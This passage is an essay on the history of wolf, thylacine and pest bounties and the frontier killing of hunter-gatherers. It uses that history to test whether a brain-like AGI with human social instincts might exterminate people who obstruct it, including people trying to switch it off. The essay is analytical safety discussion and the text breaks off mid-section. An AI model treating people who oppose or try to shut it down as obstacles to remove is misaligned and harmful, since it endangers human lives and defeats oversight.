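# The extermination of predators and pests, and whether a humanlike AI would treat people the same way

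## What it means to exterminate an animal for being in the way

Since antiquity, farmers and governments have tried to get rid of animals that eat livestock and crops. They have trapped, shot and poisoned wolves, bears, big cats, rodents, birds and insects, and have often paid other people to do it. Some campaigns eliminated an animal from an entire country, and a few helped drive a species extinct. During the twentieth century, several governments began to protect predators they had once paid hunters to kill. Wolves and other large carnivores have since returned to farming districts where they had long been absent, and people are again debating whether to kill them.

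Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also draw on this history. Some of them hope to make a future AI safe by giving it motives like ours, and what people did to wolves is an obvious objection. Whether the comparison holds depends first on what kind of killing it was.

### Use, side effect and obstruction

People destroy animals by using them, by harming them while doing something else, and by killing them because they are in the way.

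People can exterminate an animal they find useful. In 1741 the naturalist Georg Steller described a giant sea cow in the Commander Islands, off Kamchatka. Fur hunters who stopped there for provisions killed the animals for meat, and by 1768 they seem to have killed the last one. Still, the hunters benefited from having sea cows there, and people who live off an animal and can control the supply have a reason to hold back. The Hudson's Bay Company, which ran the fur trade over much of what is now Canada, set quotas on beaver in the 1820s because its managers wanted pelts to sell in later years.

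Harming animals as a side effect is different from setting out to kill them. In the early 1940s a lumber company cut down an old swamp forest in Louisiana that held the last well-documented ivory-billed woodpeckers in the United States. The loggers earned nothing from the loss of the birds, and would have left them alone if they could have lived on cleared farmland.

A shepherd who shoots a wolf and leaves it on the hill benefits only from the wolf's absence. He keeps the lambs it would have killed, but he doesn't eat the wolf or make any money from its carcass.

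A fur trader, a logger and a shepherd may all kill animals, but they would fare differently if the animals all moved away one night and never came back. The fur trader would be ruined, the logger wouldn't notice, and the shepherd would have what he wanted without having to shoot them.

The contrast between killing animals for their products and killing them for being in the way is sharpest when few are left. Suppose a pair of beavers and their young yield pelts worth $1,000 a year, as long as the trapper leaves the pair alone. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that income is worth $20,000 today, so a trapper who kills the pair gives up $20,000 for the price of two skins. Now suppose a pair of wolves and their young kill $1,000 worth of sheep a year. By the same calculation, it is worth paying up to $20,000 to be rid of them. The last pair's ability to breed makes it valuable to the trapper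 but dangerous to the shepherd. Only cost restrains the shepherd, because the last wolves are usually the hardest to find. If poison is cheap or somebody else pays the hunter, he has no self-interested reason to stop.

Animal welfare researchers tend to classify harm to animals differently. *Four types of activities that affect animals* (Fraser and MacRae, 2011) groups pest control with slaughter, hunting and toxicology testing, because people do the harm deliberately in all of them. It divides unintended harm into direct harm, from activities such as crop production, transport and night-time lighting, and harm from disturbing ecological systems, through habitat destruction, introduced species, pollution and climate change. This may well be the better scheme for judging what happens to the animal, but it leaves out whether the killer wants any animals to survive, which is what matters for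 extermination.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a reason good enough to justify causing some harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify causing the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes how the philosopher Warren Quinn recast this as a distinction between direct and indirect agency. Quinn also divided direct agency into cases where the agent profits from the victim's presence and cases where the agent wants to remove an obstacle that the victim presents. He was writing about harm to human beings, but his division also fits the trapper, who profits from the animal, and the shepherd, who wants it out of the way.

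In real cases the motives are mixed. Many men who killed wolves to protect cattle also sold the skins, and a good price for pelts could speed up the killing while wolves were common. The Hudson's Bay Company held both attitudes towards the beaver. In the Snake River country, south of its main territory, its governor George Simpson told his trappers to clear out all the beaver so that American rivals would have no reason to come. The trappers still sold the pelts, but the company wanted the beaver gone and gave up the restraint it practised further north.

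People may spare an animal that bothers them if it is also useful. Bees sting, but they pollinate crops. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives bees as an example of a much weaker species that the stronger one has good reason to keep. Its other example comes from Ethiopia, where gelada monkeys let wolves wander close to their young. The leading hypothesis is that the wolves keep other predators away, catch rodents more easily among the monkeys, and have learned to leave the infants alone. An animal that is purely an obstacle brings no such benefit, so its survival depends on how hard or expensive it is to kill, or on somebody caring about it for its own sake.

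### Pest, control, eradication, extinction

A *pest* is an animal that people consider harmful to some purpose of theirs, usually farming. The word describes a conflict with people and is not a zoological category. Australian farmers consider the European rabbit one of their worst pests and poison it. In Spain, where the rabbit is native and has become scarce, conservationists breed and release it, partly because the endangered Iberian lynx eats little else.

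*Control* means keeping a pest's numbers down without trying to eliminate it. *Predator control* is the killing or removal of carnivores to protect livestock or game. *Eradication* is a campaign to bring a population to zero, in a defined area or worldwide. Between 2011 and 2015, for example, helicopter crews spread poisoned bait over South Georgia to save the island's nesting seabirds from rats, and surveyors found no rats there in 2018.

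The two remaining words describe outcomes, regardless of intent. *Extirpation* is the complete loss of a species from one region while it survives elsewhere. Wolves, for example, disappeared from Britain centuries ago but survived in Spain and Russia. *Extinction* is the death of the last member of a species anywhere. An eradication campaign can fail to extirpate its target, and loggers can cause an extinction without thinking about the animal at all. Here, to *exterminate* animals means to try to leave none alive and to come close to succeeding.

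### A machine with human instincts

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI able to do the full range of things that human minds can do. *Brain-like AGI* would learn, and acquire its wants, by methods resembling those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes has written more than any other researcher about making such a machine safe. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he holds that human intelligence comes from a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks this algorithm differs from the large language models behind today's chatbots and is more powerful. He says nobody knows how it works, but he expects somebody to copy or reinvent it eventually. By his own account, he is one of the few people who expect the field to turn this way, so everything that follows depends on a machine that may never be built.

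Such a machine would need a *reward function*, the part of a learning system that marks outcomes as good or bad and so shapes the system's goals. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by practice. If the programmers give it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it gets steadily better at winning. If they swap the two signs, a tiny change to the code, it gets steadily better at losing. He argues that the brain has a reward function too, made up of innate drives that make pain bad and food good when you are hungry.

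Byrnes writes that no one knows which reward function would make a powerful AGI care about people. As an example of the difficulty, he says that programmers who try to punish an AI for lying will in practice punish it for getting caught lying, since only detected lies can trigger the penalty. An AI trained that way may not learn to be honest.

*Social instincts*, the inborn human drives behind compassion, pride, spite and the wish for approval, are of interest because humans are the only known case of general intelligence and they sometimes look after one another. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of Byrnes's online introduction to brain-like AGI (revised January 2026), places innate drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make up less than a tenth of the brain and steer the much larger part that learns. Intelligence does not require the social drives, since high-functioning sociopaths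 seem to lack some of them and still understand the world well. Engineers could therefore build a capable AGI with no compassion, and Byrnes expects them to do so unless somebody first works out how the instincts operate and then persuades developers to include them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight. He also warns that an AGI would not grow up in a human body or a human culture, so the same drives might make it behave differently.

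Suppose, though, that the engineers succeed. The argument from the history of pests then runs as follows.

1. Humans have social instincts.
2. Humans with those instincts exterminated animals that obstructed them.
3. An AGI with the same instincts might therefore do likewise to people who obstruct it.

This is an argument by analogy, and it concludes only that a humanlike AGI might exterminate people who are in its way. People could obstruct an AGI in ordinary ways, by refusing it land or electricity, or by trying to switch it off. Being killed as an obstacle is a different worry from the familiar ones, in which an AGI kills people as a side effect, as builders kill ants on a building site, or to put their atoms to better use. The argument also assumes that the AGI has working human compassion, which is what the hopeful researchers mainly want, and that this may not be enough. Leaving out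 spite doesn't obviously solve the problem, since a kind shepherd who is fond of his dog may kill wolves without hating them.

The argument could break in three places, and history has something to say about each.

One objection is that all the victims in step 2 are animals. People feel compassion most strongly for other people, and wolves may fall outside their *moral circle*, the set of beings whose welfare they care about for their own sake. If that is why people could exterminate wolves, then an AGI whose moral circle included humans would have no more reason to exterminate them than a shepherd has to shoot his neighbour over a boundary wall. We can test this by looking for cases where the obstacle was human. If stock farmers cleared other people from grazing land by the methods they used on predators, then belonging to the same species protected people less than the objection implies.

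Poverty and cheap poison may also have driven the killing, and perhaps people exterminated predators only when both were present. A family that lives on forty sheep cannot easily bear losing some to a wolf. A rich and capable AGI might lose very little by working around human objections, as a wealthy state can afford to pay farmers for dead sheep, but it would probably find killing easier than any farmer ever did. So it matters whether need or ease contributed more to the killing, which we can judge by whether it declined as people needed it less and whether it spread when new poisons and public money made it easy.

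The last doubt is about how long people went on exterminating predators. Several countries that had paid for dead wolves later made it a crime to kill one. If people stopped because they had learned more about predators and had become secure enough to tolerate them, then an AGI that knew a great deal and had everything it needed from the start might never exterminate anything. The change is less reassuring if it came only after the wolves were gone and the conflict had ended, or if it weakened once wolves began to kill sheep again. And once people have wiped out a population, a change of mind can help it only if the species survives somewhere else.

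## Bounties and poison, from antiquity to 1914

Plutarch, in *Life of Solon, 23*, mentions one of the earliest known rewards for killing a predator. Solon, who rewrote the laws of Athens in the early sixth century BC, paid five drachmas for a wolf and one for a whelp. Citing an older writer, Plutarch adds that five drachmas was the price of an ox and one the price of a sheep. He lived about seven hundred years after Solon and may have the sums wrong, but his explanation that the land around Athens suited grazing better than ploughing is believable.

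A reward as large as an ox for a dead wolf changes who does the killing. It attracts people who hunt for the *bounty*, a payment for proof that an animal is dead, and they need there to be wolves to kill next year. Governments that offered bounties were therefore relying on hunters who, unlike shepherds, would lose income if the wolves disappeared.

### Rewards before 1800

Some rulers ordered their officials to have wolves killed instead of paying a bounty for each one. Around the year 800, Charlemagne's court told the stewards of the royal estates to report how many wolves they had caught, send in the skins, and hunt the cubs every May with poison, hooks, pits and dogs. In 813 it ordered local officials to keep two wolf hunters each, and excused the hunters from military service. France had official wolf hunters, on and off, for the next thousand years, and still had wolves in the nineteenth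 century.

English kings issued similar commissions. In 1281 Edward I told Peter Corbet to destroy all the wolves he could find in five western counties. Wolves seem to have died out in England by about 1500, though nobody recorded the last one. By then farmers had cleared most of the woodland, and the country's main exports were wool and woollen cloth. Scotland's wolves died out in the seventeenth century, after which none could return to England by land.

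Parliament meanwhile turned to smaller animals. In 1532 it made parishes keep nets for catching crows, rooks and choughs. In 1566 it told churchwardens to raise a local tax to pay for the heads of a long list of birds and mammals that people accused of eating grain, fruit, poultry or fish. Parishes paid twopence for a hedgehog, because farmers believed that hedgehogs sucked milk from cows lying down at night. They were still paying for hedgehogs in the eighteenth century and for sparrows, by the dozen, in the nineteenth. Neither animal came close to disappearing, because the sums were tiny, some parishes hardly bothered, and both species lived nearly everywhere.

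Wolves survived longer in Ireland. In 1653, after Cromwell's conquest, the government in Dublin offered £6 for a bitch wolf, £5 for a dog wolf, £2 for a cub old enough to hunt and ten shillings for one still suckling. It had already banned the export of wolfhounds. £6 was a large sum, and it made sense to offer the most for the animal that could bear more wolves. By tradition, the last Irish wolf died in 1786.

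English colonists took the practice to North America. They let their cattle, pigs and sheep graze at the edges of small settlements with little protection, and wolves soon learned that the animals were easy to kill, as PBS's *Wolf Wars* explains. In 1630, the court of Massachusetts Bay Colony ordered a bounty for killing wolves. Livestock owners had to pay the hunter a penny for each of their cows or horses and a halfpenny for each of their pigs or goats, so those who benefited shared the cost. *The History of the Eradication of the Wolf in Montana* (Curnow, 1969) dates the continent's first bounty law to that year but mistakenly credits neighbouring Plymouth Colony. Eventually every colony had a wolf bounty.

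### Why a fixed reward stops short

Suppose a hunter needs 400 days to find and kill the last wolf in a district, 200 days to kill one of the last two, and so on, down to two days when there are 200. His food, horse and time cost $2 a day. Killing a wolf therefore costs him $4 when there are 200, $8 when there are 100, $20 when there are 40, and $800 when there is only one. If the county pays $20 a head, hunters will stop when about 40 wolves remain. Doubling the bounty to $40 would only bring the number down to about 20.

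The forty survivors then breed. If they add twelve wolves a year, hunters will kill roughly twelve a year, and the county will pay $240 annually without reducing the population. At 5 per cent interest, paying that sum forever is equivalent to paying $4,800 today. Men on a daily wage could kill all forty for about $3,400, provided they finished before the next litters arrived. The county would save money by having all the wolves killed, but hunters paid $20 a head have no reason to do it.

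Montana's records look similar. Hunters had to show the skin to an official to collect the bounty, so the state kept a count, which Curnow took from the certificate books.

| Year | State bounty for an adult wolf | Wolves presented for payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1884 | $1 | 5,450 |
| 1896 | $3 | 5,866 |
| 1900 | $5 | 3,832 |
| 1906 | $10 | 1,743 |
| 1912 | $15 | 1,233 |

The legislature raised the reward fifteenfold, and the yearly catch fell by more than three-quarters. Ranchers added their own rewards. One association near Fort Benton paid professional wolf hunters, known as wolfers, $5 a head in 1893, and cattlemen on the Teton River later offered $50. In Wyoming, to the south, hunters also collected both state and private rewards. Bernhisel reports in *When Wyoming won the wolf war* that by 1910 hunters there had killed 20,819 wolves and collected $67,866 in state bounties. That year one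 association offered $30 for a male, $40 for a female, another $20 if she was pregnant, and $10 for each pup. In the Lost Cabin district, a hunter who combined every reward with the price of the pelt could earn $90 from one adult.

The most effective change in Montana came in 1901, when the legislature set the bounty for a wolf pup at $5, the same as for an adult. Hunters had mostly poisoned adults until then, but now they began searching for dens in spring, when the pack has to stay close by. One man sent his small son into the dens to fetch the pups. In nine months hunters brought in 3,938 pups and 1,403 adults. Curnow thinks the wolf population had been replacing its losses until then but could not afterwards. He also thinks homesteaders contributed to the decline by taking over the creek bottoms where wolves made their dens.

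Governments could also run out of money for bounties before they had exterminated the animals. Commissioners in Mahaska County, Iowa, stopped paying in 1845 because their treasury was nearly empty, even though they paid only fifty cents a scalp. In 1887 Montana added ground squirrels and prairie dogs to its bounty list. Within months hunters had presented 712,199 ground squirrels and 189,678 prairie dogs, at a cost of more than $61,000. The governor called a special session, and the legislators, who wanted to go home, abolished every bounty, including the one on wolves.

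### Cheating, and raising animals for the reward

Governments paid bounties for a piece of the animal, so people found ways to supply the piece without killing the animals the government wanted killed. Montana officials punched an inch-wide hole in each ear of a wolf skin so that nobody could claim a second bounty on it. Hunters still passed off dogs as wolves and brought in skins from neighbouring states. Curnow could not estimate the amount of fraud, though stockmen and legislators at the time thought it considerable.

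*Government Bounties*, an article in the Iowa history magazine *The Palimpsest*, describes an alleged practice closer to farming. In 1892 Iowa raised its bounty to $5 for an adult wolf and $2 for a cub. *The Iowa Homestead*, a farm journal, then accused some farmers, without offering proof, of letting wolves feed on the neighbours' sheep and pigs, collecting a litter of cubs each spring, and carrying them across the county line if the next county paid more. This would have been sensible. A farmer who killed the year's cubs but spared the mother, treating wolves as the Hudson's Bay Company treated beaver, could expect another litter the next year.

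A case in Hanoi is better documented. In 1902, French officials who feared plague hired rat catchers to clear the city's sewers, which the French had built and where rats were thriving. When the catchers could not keep up, the officials offered residents a small payment for each rat's tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails. But people began to see live rats without tails, which could still breed, and inspectors found residents raising rats on the edge of the city. The officials cancelled the payment. The evidence is thin for a similar story about cobras in colonial Delhi, which economists tell more often.

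### Strychnine

In the numerical example, a hunter has to find each wolf. Poison saves him the search, because the wolf comes to the bait. French chemists isolated strychnine in 1818 from the seeds of an Asian tree. It makes the muscles convulse until the animal can no longer breathe, and a small amount hidden in meat is enough to kill. By the mid-1800s, a man of modest means could buy enough for a season.

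Wolf hunting became an industry in Montana in the 1860s. Snow stopped the freight trade every winter, and idle teamsters and steamboat hands went out on the plains. They shot a buffalo every three or four miles, put strychnine into its entrails, tongue and flanks, and rode round every day or two to skin whatever had died. A single carcass could kill a hundred wolves. It also killed foxes, coyotes, bears and the dogs of the Indians, who hated the wolfers for it. A season's supplies cost $120 to $200, and in an average winter a wolfer made $1,000 to $1,500 at about $2 a skin. Curnow estimates that they killed more than 100,000 wolves a year between 1870 and 1877, but the figure is partly guesswork because many of the shipping records are lost.

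The wolfers killed wolves for their skins, at a time when eastern Montana still had few cattle for wolves to eat. Curnow thinks wolves grew more numerous in the late 1870s even at that rate of killing, because buffalo hunters took the hides and left the meat. By 1884 the buffalo had virtually disappeared from the plains, and ranchers had just driven hundreds of thousands of cattle onto the same grass. The wolves turned to cattle, and Montana passed its first workable bounty law in 1883.

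Fencing made ranchers more aware of their losses. On the open range an owner might see his herd three or four times a year and could not say what had killed a missing calf. The winter of 1886–87 killed as few as 4 per cent of the cattle in some districts and more than 90 per cent in others. After that winter, ranchers bought land, put up barbed wire, grew hay and counted their animals, and they discovered how many they were losing. The wire did little to keep wolves out, and the wolf-proof designs that federal officials later published did not suit Montana. Sheep had been fairly safe while herders stayed with small flocks. As the flocks grew in the 1890s, herders could no longer guard them as well, and wolves killed more sheep.

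Poison became less effective as surviving wolves learned to avoid it. By 1894, according to a Fort Benton newspaper, wolfers thought everyone should stop using poison for at least three years because wolves now refused to eat anything they found dead. Curnow believes the wolves were avoiding the smell of the men who had set the bait. In 1905 the legislature tried disease instead, instructing the state veterinarian to infect captured wolves and coyotes with mange, a parasitic skin disease, and release them in eight counties. Federal officials warned that the mange might spread to cattle and sheep. The state continued until at least 1916 with little effect on wolves, probably because sick wolves seldom mixed with wolves outside their families.

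### Islands and flocks

Strychnine did the most damage where animals had no wild country to retreat to. The Falkland Islands wolf, or warrah, was the only land mammal native to the islands, and it was so unafraid of people that a man could hold out meat in one hand and stab it with the other. When Charles Darwin visited in the 1830s, he predicted that it would become extinct, like the dodo, once settlers arrived. Fur hunters killed many, and Scottish sheep farmers poisoned the rest. The last known warrah died on West Falkland in 1876.

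In the 1870s, the Japanese government was setting up American-style horse and cattle ranches on the northern island of Hokkaido, and it hired an Ohio rancher, Edwin Dun, to help run them. When wolves began killing foals at one of the main ranches, Dun bought up strychnine in Japan and ordered more from San Francisco. Officials added a bounty and raised it several times. Meanwhile, hunters and a severe winter had killed much of the deer the wolves lived on. The Hokkaido wolf seems to have died out by about 1889, little more than a decade after the poisoning began.

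Farmers in the eastern and southern United States shot the Carolina parakeet, a green and yellow parrot, when flocks came into their orchards and grain fields. When some birds fell, the others circled back over them, calling, so a farmer could kill most of a flock without moving. This took no poison, and each bird took hardly more effort than the last. Trappers also sold parakeets as pets, and loggers cut down the river forests where they nested. Historians still disagree about how much each of these contributed to the extinction. The last known bird died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1918.

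### The thylacine

The thylacine, a striped marsupial about the size of a large dog, once lived across Australia and New Guinea, but by the time Europeans settled in Tasmania in the early 1800s it survived only there. The National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine* puts its numbers then at up to 5,000. Colonists called it a hyena, a wolf and, increasingly, a tiger.

The Van Diemen's Land Company, a British wool company with a large estate, Woolnorth, in north-west Tasmania, offered the first bounties on thylacines. The University of Tasmania's *The Real Thylacine?* dates them to 1830 and 1839. Wool prices fell in the 1880s, and in 1884 graziers at Buckland on the east coast formed an association to pay for dead thylacines. John Lyne, a wool-grower and member of the colonial parliament in Hobart, campaigned there for a government bounty. His family described their past to a visiting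 journalist as almost sixty years of warfare against Aboriginal people and wild animals. One newspaper mocked Lyne for finding wild beasts on the east coast more terrible than anything in the jungles of India, but from 1888 the government paid £1 for an adult thylacine and ten shillings for a young one.

For *The thylacine's last straw*, the Australian psychologist Paddle (2012) went through the government ledgers and many of the police records. He counted 2,209 thylacine bounties, 2,050 for adults and 159 for young. Officials paid for 66 animals in the first eight months and usually for between 90 and 135 a year after that, with a peak of 168 in 1901. They paid for 116 in 1905, 46 in 1906, 17 in 1908 and two in the first half of 1909, when the government closed the scheme. The total killed was higher because companies also paid for thylacines and some killings went unrewarded. The National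 Museum estimates that people killed at least 3,500 between 1830 and the 1920s.

Montana had to keep raising its reward as wolves became scarce, but Tasmania never paid more than £1, perhaps because of who did the killing. Woolnorth employed a "tigerman", and Haygarth, in *Theophilus Jones and the thylacine*, has found the 1903 contract of one, Ernest Warde. For £20 and rations, he had to destroy thylacines, Tasmanian devils and other vermin, look after cattle and sheep, mend fences and cook for visiting stockmen. Haygarth concludes that the tigermen were ordinary stockmen who hunted, and who were more interested in possum skins. Men all over the island snared possums and wallabies, and thylacines ate the catch. A man already checking his snares needed almost no extra effort to kill a thylacine, so its rarity gave it little protection. Killing it also protected his skins, so it would have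 been worth doing even without a bounty.

#### Was there a disease?

Paddle argues that an epidemic, as well as hunting, caused the decline. The zoo at Launceston, in the north-east, obtained 21 thylacines between 1885 and 1893 but could get none for the next five years. At St Helens police station, also in the north-east, hunters claimed bounties on five adults in the six months from October 1896 and on none in the remaining twelve years of the scheme. Curators and trappers described bare, bleeding skin, diarrhoea and weakness in thylacines, and similar symptoms in Tasmanian devils. Melbourne Zoo held or bought 19 thylacines between August 1900 and March 1902, and only one was alive by December 1902.

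Paddle attributes the rise in bounty figures around 1900 to the same outbreak. At Woolnorth, hunters killed 66 thylacines between 1874 and 1883 and 29 in the following ten years, as expected of a shrinking population. In 1900 and 1901 they killed 28, although the company had not raised its payment or employed more men. Paddle suggests that sick animals were easier to catch. He also notes that the killing at Woolnorth before the outbreak would probably have wiped out the local population anyway.

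Prowse, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *No need for disease*, asked whether the known effects of European settlement could account for the thylacine's extinction without an epidemic. They began with a standard population model, which simulates births and deaths year by year to estimate how often the animals die out. In this model the thylacines usually survived, even when the researchers added disease between 1906 and 1909. They died out only if the researchers assumed a very heavy human kill, a small starting population or very slow breeding. This is plausible because bounty claims averaged about 105 a year, which would be only 5 per cent of a population of 2,000.

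The researchers then linked the thylacine model to models of its prey and of the plants the prey ate. In the linked model, described in *Metamodels for Transdisciplinary Analysis of Wildlife Population Dynamics*, vegetation grows with rainfall, and kangaroos and wallabies multiply when there is more vegetation. Sheep eat the same plants, colonists shoot the kangaroos and wallabies and convert their habitat, and thylacines breed less well when prey is scarce. The simulated thylacines readily died out without any disease. In Mongabay's *Man drove Tasmanian tiger to extinction in Australia* (2013), Prowse says the simulations also reproduced the sudden crash after 1905, which had been one of the main reasons for suspecting an epidemic.

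The modelling shows that thylacines could have died out without disease, but the zoo records are good evidence that they were falling ill. The model's result also depends on numbers nobody measured at the time, such as how many thylacines there were in 1888. If the linked model is right, bounty hunting alone would probably have left some thylacines alive, and they died out because sheep also ate the grass that fed their prey. Colonists killed thylacines deliberately for being in the way, but some of the harm was a side effect of keeping sheep.

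The last known wild thylacine was caught in 1933. The government protected the species on 10 July 1936, and the last captive died in Hobart Zoo 59 days later, on the night of 7 September. Paddle had earlier written that the zoo threw the body out with the rubbish, but Paddle (2023), working with Kathryn Medlock, reported that the animal was an old female and that the Tasmanian Museum had kept her remains without recognising them. *New study reveals that the Tasmanian tiger might have survived to 1980s* (University of Tasmania, 2023) describes a study of 1,237 reported sightings and other records from 1910 onwards. The study found that the animal's range shrank quickly after the bounty years, but that a remnant could have survived in the wild for decades.

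### How much harm the animals did

Wolves certainly ate cattle. Granville Stuart, a leading Montana rancher, reported in 1881 that he had lost 13 per cent of his animals in a year. He attributed 5 percentage points of that loss to Indians, 5 to predators and 3 to storms, and did not sound alarmed. In 1894 ranchers answering a state bureau's questionnaire reported losing an average of 22.5 per cent of their calves to predators, and those in one county claimed more than half.

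Curnow does not believe the 1894 figures, and he is probably right. No ranching business could have survived such losses for more than a year or two, yet Montana shipped 82,134 cattle in 1887 and 306,460 in 1895. The ranchers were campaigning for a bigger bounty, and once they got one, in 1895, the reports of huge losses stopped. They may well have believed some of what they said. Coyotes fed on animals that had died of cold or disease, and the remains looked just like a wolf kill. A pack with pups also kills close to the den night after night, so a rancher who rode out in late spring might find a dozen half-eaten calves in one place. In 1899 sheep owners blamed wolves for the loss of 25,816 animals, less than 1 per cent of the state's sheep. Stuart's figure of 5 per cent, from before anyone was lobbying, is more believable.

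The case against the thylacine was weaker. The journalist E. Richall Richardson toured Tasmania in the late 1870s and found that when an owner counted his flock and some sheep were missing, the rule was to "blame the tiger". He compared the shepherd to a housemaid who breaks the sugar basin and blames the cat. Theophilus Jones, who toured a few years later, called the thylacine the worst sheep-killer on the island, but Haygarth points out that Jones was also selling life insurance to the graziers he interviewed. In a magazine essay, Paddle blames the losses mainly on packs of stray dogs, unsuitable land and poor managers, and the National Museum agrees about the dogs and the management. It isn't clear that a thylacine could easily kill a grown sheep. *Reconstruction of the Cortical Maps of the Tasmanian Tiger* cites a study of thylacine teeth that suggests prey of 1 to 5 kilograms, while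 analyses of the skull conflict.

Poverty explains only part of the killing. Hardship did matter in Tasmania, where graziers demanded a bounty when wool was doing badly. But in Montana the loudest demands came in the 1890s, during a recovery interrupted only by a short depression, and legislators kept raising the bounty after 1900, when there were fewer wolves. Ranchers were also spending other people's money, at least until 1901, when the state put a special tax on livestock to fund the bounties. Ranchers in valleys without wolves then complained about the tax.

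### Why some species survived

British India ran one of the world's largest bounty schemes, partly because tigers, leopards and wolves there killed people as well as cattle. Working from official returns, the historian Mahesh Rangarajan estimated that more than 80,000 tigers, 150,000 leopards and 200,000 wolves were killed between 1875 and 1925. That is many times more animals than the thylacine population of Tasmania at its peak, yet India still has all three species. They had forests, hills and princely states to live in, and hunters could not clear every district at once.

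Animals that breed fast can also replace heavy losses. Wolves usually have four to six pups a year, while a thylacine pair raised up to four young every second year, and the young stayed with their parents for a year or more. Coyotes withstood hunting even better than wolves. Iowa's bounty law counted them as wolves, and their numbers fell until about 1890. They then increased, even though the bounty on an adult rose from $1 to $5 and, in 1913, to $20. In the twenty years to 1937, 35 of Iowa's 99 counties paid bounties on wolves or coyotes every year. In Montana, people killed more than 700,000 ground squirrels in 1887, with little effect on the population.

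By 1914, state bounties had made wolves scarce in Montana, and from 1915 the federal government sent its own salaried hunters after those that remained. But wolves breed fast, plenty still lived across the border in Canada, and a wolf can travel over a hundred miles in a day.

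## Hunter-gatherers killed as obstacles to stock farming

In southern Africa, Tierra del Fuego, Australia and California, stock farmers moved onto land where hunter-gatherers lived, and the hunter-gatherers killed and ate some of the farmers' sheep and cattle. If farmers were willing to exterminate wolves only because wolves were not human, we would expect them to have treated these people very differently.

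In *'We are Determined to Exterminate Them'*, Adhikari (2014) asks why contact between stock farmers and hunter-gatherers so often ended in the near destruction of the hunter-gatherers. He finds much the same sequence on several continents. Farmers take the springs and river banks. Their herds eat the wild pasture and trample edible plants, and the farmers shoot the game. Hungry hunter-gatherers then kill livestock, partly for food and partly to drive the farmers out. The farmers retaliate against the raiders, and later against anyone of the same people. By then officials have either approved the killing or stopped trying to prevent it.

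Hunter-gatherer societies collapsed fastest where farming was most profitable. Farmers in Tasmania and Victoria sold wool to Britain, and Aboriginal societies there collapsed within about fifteen years of the start of large-scale sheep farming. At the Cape of Good Hope, where farmers had a small market for meat, the collapse took more than a century. This is evidence against poverty as the main cause, although Adhikari adds that many frontier farmers were in debt and lived in fear of attack.

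Stock farmers on three continents justified killing hunter-gatherer women and children by saying that the children would grow up to be a threat and the women would bear more of them. Willem Barend, one of the Griqua, a cattle-keeping people north of the Cape Colony, said in 1830 that the children grew up to mischief and the women bred them. A Queensland farmer of the 1880s shot women because they gave birth to cattle killers. In California, a stock manager named H.L. Hall remarked that a nit, the egg of a louse, would make a louse. Legislators applied the same reasoning to wolves when they set higher bounties for females. Adhikari thinks racial contempt made the killing easier but was not its main cause. His best evidence is the Griqua, who were mostly of African descent and who, once they began raising cattle for sale, killed hunter-gatherers as readily as Europeans did.

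### The San of the Cape frontier

The San lived in small bands across the interior of what is now South Africa. From about 1700, Dutch-speaking migrant farmers known as trekboers moved into their country with sheep and cattle. The Dutch East India Company, the trading company that governed the Cape, leased them farms of 2,400 hectares. By 1770 there were only about 600 independent stock owners, but they settled at the springs and so controlled the dry land around them. *The Anatomy of a South African Genocide* (Adhikari, 2010) describes how they also shot huge numbers of game to make dried meat.

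San raiders took livestock for food, and often destroyed what they could not take. In 1792 they captured 6,000 sheep and 253 cattle from the Company's main meat suppliers. They also killed herders, most of them Khoikhoi, a herding people whose land and livestock the colonists had already taken. In one district they killed 107 herdsmen in eighteen months. From about 1770 the raids halted the colony's expansion, and some farmers abandoned their land.

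The farmers fought back with *commandos*, mounted militias that served without pay and brought their own horses. The Company supplied powder and shot, which was much cheaper than keeping soldiers on the frontier. A commando looked for campfires, surrounded the sleeping band and attacked at dawn. Its members killed nearly all the men and many of the women, and took other women and children home as servants. The largest expedition, in 1774, had orders to leave peaceful San alone. Its 250 men killed 503 people and captured 239, and only one settler died. The government twice refused commando leaders permission to kill every San they met, but granted it in June 1777.

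Adhikari writes that the farmers saw the San as little better than vermin. Travellers at the time compared the killing to hunting. The Swedish naturalist Anders Sparrman wrote in 1775 that a colonist who saw a San would chase him "with more ardour and fury than he would a wolf". In 1805 a magistrate reported that local farmers thought a heathen was not really human, but could not quite class him with the animals either.

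Farmers also trained San children as herders and house servants, a use they never had for wolf pups. Under a system the Company legalized in 1775, masters could hold these children as unpaid "apprentices" until the age of 25, and many kept them for life.

In 1792 the government tried to save San lives by offering a reward for live captives, whereas a wolf bounty paid for dead animals. Its council resolved that the San belonged to "the class of humanity" and offered 15 rixdollars, the local currency, for each one captured on an official commando, or 10 for a child under seven. Some frontiersmen nevertheless began hunting San to collect the reward.

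### The Selk'nam of Tierra del Fuego

The Selk'nam lived on the main island of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Chile and Argentina divided the island between them in 1881. The Selk'nam had no boats. They lived mostly on the guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, and on a burrowing rodent called the cururo.

Chile gave the land to sheep companies. Valencia (2016) lists grants of 123,000 hectares to one firm in 1884, a million hectares to the businessman José Nogueira around 1890, and another 350,000 to Nogueira and his brother-in-law, Mauricio Braun. The last two grants became the basis of the Sociedad Explotadora de Tierra del Fuego, founded in 1893. By 1894 the grants covered more than half of Chile's share of the island, according to *Lecciones y proyecciones del “Sumario sobre vejámenes inferidos a indígenas”* (Riesco, 2021), a study of a court inquiry into the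 treatment of the Selk'nam.

The companies' wire fences drove away the guanacos and stopped the Selk'nam from following them. The Selk'nam took sheep instead, which they called "white guanacos". After 1893 they also cut fences, let flocks escape and maimed sheep. Ranch employees hunted the Selk'nam with rifles. According to many accounts, ranching companies paid for each person killed, on delivery of a body part as proof, as counties did for wolves. These accounts rest on testimony. No government offered such a bounty, so there is no public ledger of claims like the one for the thylacine.

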